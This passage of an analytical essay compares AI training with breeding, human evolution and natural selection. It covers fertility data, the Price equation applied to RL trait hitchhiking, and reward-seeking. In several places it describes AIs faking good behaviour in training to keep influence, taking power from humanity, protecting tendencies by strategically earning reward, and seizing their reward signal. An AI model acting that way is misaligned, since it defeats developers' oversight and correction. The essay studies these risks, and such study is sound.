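Breeding also works on animals less intelligent than the breeder. No fox could work out what Belyaev was selecting for and fake tameness to pass. An AI might well understand its developers' criteria and behave accordingly, as Alex does in Cotra's story. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection is close to circular, because an AI would have to be selfish already in order to hide its selfishness. They are right that the objection does not explain where the first bad goal comes from, but that goal need not be selfish or come from the selection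 the AI is trying to evade. Any goal left over from earlier training would be enough, if the AI preferred to keep it.

Christiano accepts that the breeding programme might eventually fail. He thinks that if the smartest of the currently friendly humans ran it carefully at every stage, it would plausibly break down only "at a level very far beyond current human abilities". His breeders become more capable along with the people they breed, so they never have to judge a creature much cleverer than themselves. This matches his view that AI systems will improve gradually and that developers can keep training them throughout. The argument is weaker if capabilities rise faster than developers can check them, or if one generation of overseers misses a fault that affects how they judge the next generation.

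In the same reply, Christiano still says there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and permanently take power from humanity. He agrees with Yudkowsky that, beyond some level of ability, AIs with a wide range of motives would behave well in training to keep their influence. At that point the breeder's selection would stop working, for the reason Cotra gives.

Even a successful breeding programme might not produce what we want from a very powerful AI. The LessWrong post on breeding imagines dogs that become superintelligent. They might love and care for their owners, or replace people with creatures that make better owners, more playful and attentive than any human. The second outcome is close to the ending of AI 2027, in which creatures bred from humans supply the approval that Agent-4 likes. The post argues that someone breeding dogs to superintelligence would have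 time to breed them for better goals along the way. It suggests that developers likewise improve a model's character and abilities together, and pause often to check that the character has kept up. Companies racing one another might not pause often enough.

### Doing without analogies

After comparing AI training with breeding at length, the post says that arguing over analogies may be a distraction. Dogs and people are poor guides to some of what models do. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes changes its personality much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. People rarely change so much in response to a few recent rewards. Thinking harder about the breeding analogy would not have revealed this effect or ways of reducing it.

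*The Evolution Argument Sucks* goes further and recommends giving up the analogy even for explaining AI to newcomers. It argues that if the comparison is not close enough to prove a conclusion about AI, then people who feel it has helped them understand AI are mistaken. When a friend asked for a better analogy, the essay's writer had none to offer. Someone who has only seen objects move through air cannot learn how rockets behave in space from a familiar comparison, and has to learn it directly.

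The essay also gives an example of an analogy that misled people. In 2015 its writer expected any AI capable of intelligent behaviour to have easily observed goals, because intelligent animals do. But chatbots later held intelligent conversations while showing little sign of pursuing goals. The example is weaker now that models can work through long tasks, though a task set by a user is still different from a goal of the model's own.

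Several readers of the essay agreed about gathering direct evidence but thought it had criticised the wrong argument. One thought the real argument was the general one about low training error, with evolution as one piece of evidence for it, perhaps the central one, so dropping the analogy would not remove the worry. Another thought people use such analogies because human languages are built for describing agents, and that describing an impersonal process without them is often so cumbersome that it hides more than it explains. He also thought evolution's failure to instil its "goal" remains relevant until developers have other methods that reliably give AIs the goals they intend.

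The essay is right that experiments on models should outweigh comparisons with animals wherever experiments are possible. But the takeover stories concern AIs more capable than any that researchers have tested, in situations that no laboratory can safely reproduce. To predict how those AIs would behave from experiments on today's models, researchers need a theory of what changes as a system becomes more capable. Experiments can test parts of such a theory but can't replace it, and the history of humans, the one species that has already become highly capable, will probably continue to influence what people think the theory should be.

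## How far people have departed from reproductive fitness

Soares points to people who could have many more children and choose not to, while Cannell points to the eight billion people alive. Biologists and demographers have studied both facts for decades, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Their findings support these facts more strongly than the conclusions Soares and Cannell draw from them.

### Success without children

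In the 1980s sociobiologists, who study social behaviour as a product of natural selection, assumed that individuals use favourable conditions to increase their genetic representation in the next generation. Rich and successful people should then have more children than others. Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, reviewed the evidence from modern urban societies and found that rich and successful people have fewer, except among those who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when fertility was rising. Sociobiologists had mostly cited that group to support their assumption.

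Vining considered several attempts to fit this into the theory, and other researchers published commentaries on his article. He titled his 1987 response *Relative fitness is enough*, after the measure Cannell's critics preferred. By that measure, a rich family with two children has below-average fitness in a country where poor families have four, however fast the population grows.

Tooby and Cosmides's account of organisms as adaptation-executers, published four years after Vining's review, explains part of the puzzle. If people have drives that helped their ancestors reproduce, we shouldn't expect wealth to bring more children today. But if wealth merely had no effect on fertility, rich and poor would have about the same number of children. To explain why the rich have fewer, we also need a factor that discourages successful people from having children.

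Wealthier people did once have more children in many places. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* reports that anthropologists have often found this pattern in small-scale societies, especially where they measured wealth as food. Owning property was also associated with having more children, particularly for men. There are many exceptions, especially among people who have joined a market economy.

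The pattern tends to reverse during the demographic transition, the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones. *Fertility decline and the changing dynamics of wealth, status and inequality* (Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues, 2015) studied 22 rural Polish communities in the middle of this transition. Wealth and status generally had opposite effects on fertility, and the effects varied from one community to another. Nigerian surveys from 2003 to 2018 show a similar change in what people want. The richest men were less likely than the poorest to name a large ideal number of children (*Linkages between men's wealth status and the ideal number of children*).

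Vining's pattern may be temporary. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, find that most of the recent fall in fertility has happened outside the rich countries, and among women with less money and schooling. They expect richer and more educated people to end up with more children than poorer people, though still too few to replace themselves. This is a forecast, but it makes the comparison of rich with poor a weak basis for claims about human nature, and the overall number of children people have is a better one.

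### Birth rates and contraception

Demographers usually measure fertility as the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. A population with low mortality and no migration needs a rate of about 2.1 to maintain its size. The United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025) puts the world average at 2.2 in 2024, down from around 5 in the 1960s, and reports that more than two-thirds of people live in countries below 2.1. Estimates differ partly because many countries have incomplete birth records. *Human Extinction* (2025) lists figures from 2.2 to 2.29. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick think humanity is probably already below replacement. According to Aris (2026) in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, they put the worldwide threshold nearer 2.2 because mortality is higher in poor countries.

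The US fertility rate is at a record low of 1.6 births per woman, according to *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (Chamie, 2026). Singapore's rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade, and South Korea's is about 0.8. If South Korea's rate stayed there, every 100 people in one generation would have about 38 children and 15 grandchildren.

Low fertility rates have proved hard to reverse. Fifty-five countries and territories had rates below 1.5 by 2006. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) finds that the rate later rose by at least 0.2 in 40 of them, but that 32 of the 40 have since dropped back below 1.5.

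Modern contraception, the usual explanation in debates about AI, is only part of why people have fewer children than they could. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick find that the worldwide component of fertility peaked in 1978, and the blog Marginal Revolution, in *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), suggests birth control, with a delay, as the cause. But *Demographic Transitions* (Fernández-Villaverde and Guner, 2026) estimates that Britain's birth rate fell from 1884 to 1939, and the contraceptive pill did not go on sale until about 1960. British couples were already limiting births with cruder methods.

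Birth rates also don't show exactly how many children people want. The United Nations reports that unintended pregnancies remain common in high-fertility countries, and that in some countries many women who want to avoid pregnancy use no modern contraception. High fertility is therefore partly due to the sex drive still producing children that nobody planned. In low-fertility countries, people tend to have fewer children than they would like.

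### Three explanations

One explanation is that people's drives evolved in a different environment from today's. Yudkowsky observed in *Thou Art Godshatter* that people feel no instinctive revulsion at condoms. The drive for status may be as important as the drive for sex. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* describes human behavioural ecologists' suggestion that people evolved a psychology linking status to fitness, because status helped children survive, and that this psychology helped lower fertility. Today a person may spend years on education and a career, which leave less time for children.

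This would explain Vining's finding that successful people have fewer children. It also makes status a better example for the evolution analogy than sweetness. A sweetener fails to supply energy, whereas pursuing status can now reduce the number of children people have, even though the desire for status evolved because it led to more children. A proxy goal like this would do harm even if the system pursuing it had plenty of everything else it needed.

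A second explanation is that parents now invest more in fewer children. During the demographic transition, fertility and child mortality fell while parental investment rose. Time and money spent on a child bring a greater return when the child is more likely to survive. If parents were still pursuing descendants by this more effective method, people would not have departed very far from fitness, and the evolution analogy would lose its main example.

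The arithmetic counts against this version of the explanation. Someone with five surviving children who have two each gets ten grandchildren. To match that, someone with two children needs them to have five each, and the children of small, prosperous families rarely do. According to the Icelandic paper, wealth after the transition often goes with higher status for one's children but lower reproductive success. One commenter on Soares's essay argued that extra investment in safety also adds little, since children in rich countries now survive without much extra effort from their parents. Investing heavily in a few children could still come from a strategy that used to increase reproductive success. In that case it is another old drive in a new environment, which supports the analogy.

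A third explanation is that people learn from one another how many children to have. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner modelled the year each country's birth rate began to fall. A model using only income per head fitted poorly, scoring 0.079 on a scale where 0 means the model explains nothing. The score rose to 0.360 when they added the number of countries where the fall had already begun. Countries that were close both geographically and linguistically had the strongest effect, while closeness of only one kind made almost no difference. A threshold level of income cannot explain the timing, but the result does not show what spread between neighbouring countries. It might have been ideas about family size, knowledge of contraception or government policy.

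If culture caused much of the departure from reproductive fitness, the human case supports Pope more than Yudkowsky, because people's wants would depend heavily on what each generation learned from its surroundings and less on a fixed set of drives left over from the savannah. The corresponding worry for AI would be what a model picks up from its training text and other models. One commenter on Soares's essay went further and argued that human fitness should count the spread of a person's ideas as well as their genes. Under that definition a childless teacher is fit, but so is nearly every influential person, and the definition replaces the target that human behaviour was supposed to have missed.

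The explanations are compatible, and nobody has worked out how much each contributes. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick examined income, housing costs, childcare, women's education and urbanisation, and found that none explained the whole pattern. They settled on changes in preferences and social norms "more by elimination than by conviction". They conjecture that modern societies, built around large organisations and formal credentials, make it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Small changes in behaviour are then enough to lower fertility substantially. If half of all women have one child fewer, a fertility rate of 1.8 becomes 1.3.

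### Growth, care and continuing selection

Population growth, which Cannell points to, is evidence on the other side. The United Nations (2024) counted 8.2 billion people in 2024 and expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. Under either projection, growth will continue for some decades.

The human population grew because people used medicine and sanitation to keep themselves and their children alive, not because they wanted more descendants. World population growth peaked above 2 percent a year in the early 1960s, and Fernández-Villaverde and Guner attribute the surge to death rates falling before birth rates did. In this case old drives combined with new technology produced more copies of human genes, though the same combination later produced fewer. Cannell is right that the drives have served the genes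 well so far, but whether they continue to depends on which technologies people invent.

Parental care has lasted better than the wish for a large family. *Global fertility crisis*, in Gulf News, reports on a United Nations survey of 14,000 people in 14 countries. Most thought two or three children ideal, and nearly one in five expected to have fewer than they wanted or none. Parents also invest more in each child than they did before the demographic transition. This supports Sotala's view that selection instilled a love of children that has survived very large changes in how people live.

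Selection has not stopped. In the discussion under Soares's essay, Shoshannah Tekofsky argued that birth control has created a new selection pressure. When sex reliably led to children, wanting children made little difference to how many people had. Now people who want children have more of them than people who only want sex, so the desire for children should spread to the extent that it is heritable.

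The direction of this argument is sound, but the process would be slow. Breeders predict the response to selection with the equation

R = h²S

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, S is how far the parents differ from the population's average, counting each parent once per child. The heritability h² is the share of the variation that parents pass on through their genes, and R is the resulting change in the next generation. Suppose that parents, counted this way, wanted half a child more than the average person, and that the heritability was 0.2. The next generation would then want 0.1 more children. At that rate, adding one child to the average would take ten generations, or more than 250 years, while Singapore's fertility fell by more than a third of a child in ten years. Vining likewise concluded that the great majority of recent changes in human traits came from the environment, not genes.

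Evolution might therefore correct some of the departure from fitness over time. Thomas Kwa, another commenter, pointed out that this is little reassurance about AI, because a powerful AI might never undergo the further selection that would correct its goals.

### Would a fitness maximizer donate sperm?

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (2022) complains that people conflate two claims. The first, which he hopes is uncontroversial, is that humans do not literally optimize for inclusive fitness and regularly give some of it up for other things. The second, which he thinks is more debatable, is that a future shaped by an AI that cared about goodness only as much as we care about fitness would not be very good.

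People often answer the first claim by saying that they love their children. Soares agrees that they do, but thinks loving children is different from valuing what selection favoured. He asks whether you would object if your children gave up their genomes and moved to silicon, and whether you would let someone replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that did the same job for your genes more efficiently. Most people would care more about the child than the genome and would want to keep enjoying the scenery. These are thought experiments, but sperm banks offer men a similar choice in real life.

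*Ethical sperm donation* quotes an older report that the average donor at Cryos, Denmark's largest sperm bank, could assume he had fathered 25 children. One man on a donor registry had 70 children, and later more than 200. A man who cared only about spreading his genes would pay to donate. A commenter on *Some humans are fitness maximizers*, a reply to Soares that its writer has since disowned, imagined that such a man would also fake the entry requirements and donate under a dozen identities. But sperm banks have to pay their donors, as a commenter called TekhneMakre told Soares.

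Martin Randall replied that the sperm donation example is less decisive than it looks. He put acceptance rates at 1 to 10 percent, without giving a source, and said that customers pass over many accepted donors. Donors must also abstain from sex between visits, which makes it harder to find a partner. But even at those rates, applying is a good way for a man to increase his fitness. If accepted donors average 25 children, an application yields an average of 0.25 children at a 1 percent acceptance rate and 2.5 at 10 percent. These figures are too high if the average of 25 leaves out donors whom no customer chose. Still, 2.5 is more children than the average person has in a lifetime, and even 0.25 would be a large gain for filling in a form. Randall still counts the example as evidence that men do not maximize fitness.

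Pope's point that no ancestor had the concept of inclusive fitness may well explain why Soares's claim is true, but it isn't an objection to it. James Payor pointed out that ancestral people did have ideas close to fitness, such as having a multitude of descendants or a powerful family. Pope's point doesn't explain why, among the many men today who have those ideas, understand genetics and know that sperm banks exist, hardly any donate sperm to have more descendants.

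Tekofsky objected that she knows people, mostly women, who make every major decision according to how many children they will have and how well those children will do. Rob Bensinger suggested a test for whether such people are maximizing fitness. If parents could have more descendants by making their children poorer or less happy, a maximizer would be strongly tempted, while a loving parent would be revolted. Tekofsky later decided that much of the disagreement arose because she used "optimizer" more broadly, to include people who do the best they can within the limits of their fears and instincts. In that sense the word fits almost any animal, so her objection does not refute Soares's claim.

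His first claim therefore passes the test easily. People care a great deal about some things that used to lead to more descendants, particularly children, and hardly at all about their genes as such. That is very different from caring only slightly about anything selection favoured, and anyone who uses human behaviour to predict an AI's has to say which description they are relying on.

### One species, one transition

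Fertility statistics come from more than 200 countries, but the findings on how the decline spread suggest that these countries are not independent cases. If countries began having fewer children partly because their neighbours had, the decline is closer to a single event that spread around the world, in one species with one set of drives. One such event is enough to prove that drives which once kept a species reproducing can stop doing so within a few generations, with hardly any change in its genes. It doesn't show how often this would happen to other minds, and it is weak evidence about which drives would fail.

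The fall in human fertility is also unfinished. In *Long-term population projections*, Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023) calculate that unless fertility climbs back towards replacement, the period with more than two billion people alive will last only about 400 years and four-fifths of all human births have already happened. If fertility recovers, the present decline may in retrospect look like a brief adjustment.

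In 1960, the world's population was growing at about 2 percent a year, and in the rich countries Vining studied, successful people were having more children than others. An observer at the time could reasonably have concluded that human drives still served human genes very well. An observer in 2026 could reasonably conclude the opposite, even though people's genes have barely changed.

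## Whether reinforcement learning selects traits as natural selection does

Researchers who train a language model can save a copy after every update and measure how common a behaviour was at each step, whereas demographers have only one fertility transition to study, and it isn't over. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show that a formula from evolutionary biology applies to reinforcement learning, and use it to analyse how a behaviour spread even though nobody rewarded it.

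### The Price equation

George Price published his equation in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait, meaning any measurable tendency. The equation uses a population, a trait score for each member, and a number for how well each member reproduces. Soubki and colleagues identify all three in RL. Their population consists of questions paired with answers the model might give, and the frequency of each pair is its probability. Updating the model's parameters changes these frequencies, much as breeding changes the frequencies of pale and dark moths.

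Let w be the probability of a pair after the update divided by its probability before. Let s be the pair's trait score, for example 1 if the answer follows a suggestion from the user and 0 if it does not. Write E[ ] for an average over all pairs, using the probabilities from before the update. Probabilities add up to 1 both before and after, so w averages exactly 1. (This assumes that no answer goes from impossible to possible. Language models satisfy the assumption because they give every answer at least a tiny probability.)

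To find an average after the update, we can multiply each pair by its w and average in the old way. If the update also changes a pair's score by Δs, the change in the average trait is

ΔT = E[w(s + Δs)] − E[s]

= E[ws] − E[s] + E[wΔs]

= Cov(w, s) + E[wΔs]

The last step works because E[w] is 1, so E[s] equals E[w]E[s], and E[ws] − E[w]E[s] is by definition the covariance of w and s. The covariance is positive if the pairs that become more likely tend to have high trait scores.

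The first term, Cov(w, s), is the selection part, which covers changes in how common the members are. The second, E[wΔs], is the transmission part, which covers changes in the members themselves. In animals, transmission matters when offspring differ systematically from their parents, as when the children of tall parents grow up short because food is scarce. The transmission part is zero for any trait visible in an answer's text, because the text stays the same whichever version of the model produces it. A flattering answer, for example, is equally flattering from either version. Traits inside the network are harder to handle, because an update can change how the network represents a concept, and a researcher who keeps using the old measure may be measuring something else.

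### A behaviour that spreads without reward

Suppose there are ten equally likely answers to questions that each come with a hint from the user. Five are correct, and four follow the hint, including three of the correct ones. The reward depends only on correctness, and the update multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.25 and of each wrong answer by 0.75.

| Kind of answer | Share before | w | Share after |
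|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the hint, correct | 0.30 | 1.25 | 0.375 |
| Follows the hint, wrong | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| Ignores the hint, correct | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.250 |
| Ignores the hint, wrong | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.300 |

Suppose a model gives ten answers, four of which follow a hint. Three of those four are correct, against two of the other six, so rewarding correctness also rewards following hints. If training gives correct answers a weight of 1.25 and incorrect ones 0.75, the share of answers that follow the hint rises from 0.40 to 0.375 + 0.075 = 0.45. The Price equation gives the same increase, since the covariance between weight (w) and hint-following (s) is E[ws] − E[w]E[s] = 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05. If only two of the four hint-following answers had been correct, with five of the ten still correct overall, the share would have stayed at 0.40.

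If training in this example continued until every answer was correct, and the correct answers kept their proportions, hint-following would level off at 60% of answers. Selection depends on differences in reward, and by then every answer would earn the same reward.

Soubki and colleagues call the process trait hitchhiking. Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, and four-option arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6. Each question came with a hint such as "My guess is B". The training method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score better than the group's average. Only correct answers earned reward. They varied how often the hint was right (10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time) and added a control without hints. Each run lasted 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers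 per question.

They then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints. Each question appeared twice, with a different wrong hint each time, to see whether changing the hint changed the answer. The models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. In the 10 percent, 25 percent and no-hint conditions, changing the hint made almost no difference.

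The reward probably explains where the threshold falls. A model that can't do the arithmetic and guesses among four options is right 25 percent of the time. Following a hint that is right 25 percent of the time wouldn't improve its score, but following one that is right half the time would double it. The models that followed hints seem to have learned the easiest way to earn the reward. Hint-following therefore differs from the floppy ears of Belyaev's foxes, which did nothing to make a fox tame.

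The covariance in the equation is the same whether a trait earns the reward or merely accompanies whatever does. Soubki and colleagues illustrate the second case, hitchhiking, with the long-tailed widowbird, an African species whose breeding males have tail feathers about half a metre long. They describe the tail as accompanying reproductive success without causing it. But in the 1982 experiment they cite, Malte Andersson lengthened some males' tails with feathers cut from others, and the altered males attracted more mates. The tail did cause mating success, whatever its effect on the number of surviving young. Developers need to know whether a trait earns reward, because they could remove one that merely accompanies it without lowering the model's score, whereas further training would tend to bring back one that earns it.

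### How much the experiments establish

The estimates from the Price equation matched the measured change in hint-following to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means always copying the hint. The equation is an identity that holds for any change in probabilities, including a random one, so this match is not strong evidence that RL works like natural selection. Soubki and colleagues computed w by comparing the models before and after each update, and the close match shows that they sampled enough answers to estimate the terms well. They say that the equation accounts for past changes and does not forecast new ones.

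Traits that play no part in the reward can still become more or less common, depending on how they correlate with it. In a simulation, Soubki and colleagues gave a simple learner 512 questions with 16 possible answers each. They made a trait more common among good answers, more common among bad ones, or unrelated to quality, while keeping the rewards the same. The trait spread in the first case and declined in the second. It could not spread when no answer had it.

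The researchers repeated the test on traits inside a network. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Before training a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths problems, they picked 15 features: the five most strongly associated with correct answers, the five most strongly associated with wrong ones, and five associated with neither. Over 20 updates, the first group generally rose, the second generally fell, and the third stayed roughly the same. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that.

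The researchers trained only the layers above the one where they measured the features, to keep the transmission part at zero. They acknowledge that this may be impractical in realistic training. In an ordinary run, an internal measure of deceptiveness, for example, could stop tracking it partway through.

Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward for any unwanted trait that training amplifies. As with the side effects in Belyaev's foxes, this works only for traits somebody has thought to measure. It also requires a measure the model can't satisfy in an unintended way. Otherwise, the penalty will select for a hidden version of the trait.

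### From bookkeeping to forecasts

To forecast a training run, a researcher needs a rule that says what w will be before the update happens. The simplest rule comes from the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe competing strategies in a population:

dp/dt = ηp(r − r̄)

Here p is the share of one kind of behaviour, r is its reward, r̄ is the average reward over all behaviours and η is a constant that sets the speed of learning. A behaviour that earns more than the average reward spreads at a rate proportional to how common it already is.

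When only two behaviours compete, the equation implies that the logarithm of the odds between them changes at a constant rate, equal to η times the difference in their rewards. Suppose η is 1 and one behaviour earns 0.1 more than the other. If the better-rewarded behaviour starts as one answer in a thousand, it reaches half of all answers after about 69 units of time. If it starts as one in a million, it takes about 138. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer only doubles the time, so a developer can't dismiss a behaviour just because it is very rare at the start of a long run.

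RL runs are now long enough for such rare behaviours to matter. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an RL stage that ran for four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs and generated more than 100 million attempts at tasks. A behaviour that occurs once in a million attempts would appear about 100 times, even if training did nothing to spread it. How quickly it would spread depends on η, which researchers have to estimate, and an estimate from one run may not hold for another with different tasks or a different model.

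The replicator equation also only approximates what RL algorithms do. Soubki and colleagues note that in 2022 Raab, de Alfaro and Liu connected it with natural gradient learning, a version of gradient descent that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the model's output. The ordinary update differs in how it treats equally rewarded answers, and such ties matter a great deal for proxy goals. Suppose two kinds of answer both earn full reward, and the model gives the first 40 percent of the time, the second 10 percent, and answers that earn nothing the other half of the time. Under the replicator equation the two good answers grow at the same rate, so their ratio stays at 4 to 1. The ordinary update, in the simple learner that Soubki and colleagues simulated, adjusts an answer whenever the learner tries it, so the more common answer gets four times as much reinforcement. With a step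 size of 1 and a group of answers in exactly these proportions, the ratio grows to about 5.4 to 1 after one update.

A premise of the argument from evolution was that many inner drives would give the same results in training, so reward couldn't determine which one developed. If language models behave at all like the simple learner, the drive that is already more common tends to win. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from a group studying the tendencies models have before heavy RL begins, calls this kind of process rich-get-richer dynamics. It gives developers a reason to work on a model's character early, since a bad tendency from pretraining could grow during RL without ever earning more reward than a good one.

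Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. Knowing which pressure spreads a misaligned trait would let developers remove the cause instead of training against each symptom. The researchers also want measurements that can settle what are now verbal disputes, such as whether RL makes models pursue reward.

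### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A reward-seeker chooses actions because it expects them to score well with whatever grades them. Turner argued that RL agents need not become reward-seekers, and he is right that a model can learn to act well in every training task without thinking about reward. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, examines when training would still favor thinking about reward.

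In the essay's model, an AI attempts each task in one of two ways. It either reasons about how the grader will mark its work and acts on that, or relies on a local skill, which may be real competence or a shortcut specific to the task. Either approach can eventually earn full marks. The more often the AI uses an approach, the faster it improves at it, and practice on one type of task carries over somewhat to similar types.

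When an AI trains on only one type of task, reward-seeking can outcompete the local skill in two ways. It may score better at the start and stay ahead because the local skill improves slowly, or it may start level and soon pull ahead by improving faster. If the AI learns the local skill quickly, reward-seeking never becomes established.

Training on more types of task can shift reinforcement from task-specific shortcuts towards general habits. The shortcut that the maths models learned, always choosing option A, would have been worthless in a programming task, but working out what the grader rewards is useful in both. If a developer runs 1,000 updates on one type of task, a shortcut for that task can be reinforced 1,000 times. If the same updates are spread evenly over 100 types, each shortcut can be reinforced only ten times, while the habit of thinking about the grader could still be reinforced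 1,000 times if it carried over perfectly between tasks. In practice it would carry over imperfectly, but it might still be reinforced far more than any one shortcut.

In simulations of the essay's model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more types of task are needed before it takes over. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the required number of task types by about the same factor. This pattern held when the tasks differed from one another in difficulty and similarity. Apollo Research similarly expects that, for a fixed amount of training compute, greater variety will favour strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. If compute were not fixed, a run with more tasks might produce more reward-seeking simply because it was longer.

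These results conflict with the usual lesson from evolution, that training will leave an AI with many narrow drives. Varied RL would instead push an AI towards pursuing the measure of success itself. Pope argued that humans did not evolve to pursue genetic fitness because their ancestors had no concept of it. That obstacle does not apply to AI models, and researchers have already seen some of them reason about their graders without being trained to.

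The argument depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that reasoning about the grader gives better scores, at least on average. This is plausible when graders make mistakes that a model can exploit, as in Cotra's story. When the grading is accurate, thinking about the grader adds little to thinking about the task. The second is that reward-seeking carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Readers of the essay questioned this assumption. One argued that reasoning about the grader uses resources, and that a model that needs the task-specific skill anyway may do better to improve it. Another pointed out that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks and has nothing to do with reward.

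Trying to do what the user wants is useful in nearly every task, so variety in the training tasks should favor it for the same reason that it favors reward-seeking. Variety works against narrow habits like choosing option A, but it doesn't determine which general strategy wins. The essay notes that its equations would apply equally to seeking power, if power helped in enough of the training tasks. Its writer warns against taking the details seriously and proposes testing them on small models built to have a known advantage from reward-seeking.

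### Which motives survive selection

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed the behavioral selection model as a way to think about several motives at once. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes the model's basic definition, in which cognitive patterns gain or lose influence through selection. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside an AI that influences its actions, such as "if there is rubbish in view, pick it up". The model predicts that a pattern will gain influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces gets it selected, and that the outcome will also depend on how likely each pattern was before selection began. A pattern might start out likely because it is simple or common in the pretraining text.

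The Price equation describes a pattern becoming more common, and the behavioral selection model adds the question of whether the pattern caused its own success. A motive to directly pursue whatever determines selection is bound to do well. Reward-seeking is the obvious example, but Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats it as one member of a larger family. An AI could aim for a good score or for something that usually follows from one, and training would not much favour either over the other. Redwood doesn't think reward-seeking is especially favoured within this family.

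It also does not treat any of them as certain to arise. It mentions inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that an unwanted behaviour is acceptable in this exercise. A model that tries to follow instructions can then exploit a faulty test because the instructions permit it. It earns as much reward as a model that cheats, so training is less likely to replace it. This would have helped Magma, whose honest models kept losing to dishonest ones, but only with behaviour its staff had anticipated.

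### What a trait's frequency leaves open

Hint-following in the arithmetic experiment might come from a habit of copying the last letter in the question, a belief that users tend to be right, or a wish to please. All three give the same trait score, so the Price equation can track how often the behaviour occurs but cannot show whether a goal lies behind it. Researchers could score an internal feature instead, but they would first have to establish that the feature represents a goal.

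The behavioral selection model has the same limitation by design. It attributes motives to an AI because this helps predict what the AI will do, without claiming that anything inside the AI resembles a motive. This is reasonable for predicting behaviour in training, but a takeover story needs a stronger claim, because it relies on an AI planning to achieve something it has never had the chance to do.

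Even a model that certainly sought reward might not behave badly. A reader of *Physics of RL* imagined an AI rewarded according to a user's heart rate, sleep and step count. It might seize control of its reward signal, force the user to exercise forever on pain of death, which would satisfy the formula, or suggest sensible exercises, as its developers hoped. The writer replied that a reward-seeker could do the last of these, particularly if it handled unfamiliar situations by asking what a good grader would reward. The essay was measuring how an AI reasons, while the reader's three outcomes differ in what the AI does with that reasoning.

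The Price equation also can't predict how a trait will change in new situations, because its averages are taken over a particular collection of questions. Soubki and colleagues tested their models on new sums with differently worded hints, which is a modest change from training. If hint-following rises on sums, the equation can't predict whether it will also rise in medical advice. To find out, someone has to ask the model medical questions before and after training, which measures the change rather than predicting it. Brown and Young took this approach with the agents they trained in sequence, comparing more than 100 training pipelines across more than 250 unfamiliar environments, because no theory could yet predict how an agent's training history would carry over.

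### Differences that remain

Natural selection depends on mutation and the mixing of parents' genes to produce something better, whereas gradient descent computes its improvements. In pretraining, an update makes the correct next word more probable even if the model would almost never have chosen it. RL lies somewhere in between, because the model has to try an answer before it can be scored, so RL depends on variation much as selection does. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration likewise determines which motives the reward ever evaluates.

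The variation in RL is not blind, though, because a language model's attempts draw on everything it has learned. Even a bad first attempt is usually a sensible one. Success in one situation also changes behaviour in others. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied models that had learned from records of games in which a key usually worked and a hammer was sometimes the better choice. When the records contained enough examples of switching to the hammer, the models in most training runs learned to switch when it was the better choice. When the records contained too few, RL strengthened the preference for the key and left the models worse off than before. Yet in one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules, and its probability of switching under that rule still rose by 93 percentage points, presumably because success under the other rules had changed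 parameters that all the rules shared.

Something similar happens in animals when one gene affects several traits, as may have happened with the foxes. But a network shares its parameters far more widely. This makes it riskier to assume that one trait can change by itself, and it helps to explain why training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can alter a model's whole personality.

The population is different as well. Each moth survives or dies as a whole, but the "population" in the Price equation for RL is a set of possible answers from one network. These answers have no offspring or interests. The network persists from one training step to the next, and reward changes it piece by piece. If selection acts on whole models, the model that earns the most reward in every task does best. But if training strengthens particular tendencies inside a single model, a model that understood this could,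 unlike a moth, protect a tendency by earning reward only when acting on it and accepting lower scores elsewhere.

AI systems do sometimes form a population in the ordinary sense. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a lineage, which is either the copies of an agent now in use or its successive versions. People keep or discard them according to how they behave. The agent must choose between two objectives, one of which is to complete its task. All copies in a generation face the same conditions, and the lineage ends if every copy chooses the objective that those conditions don't reward.

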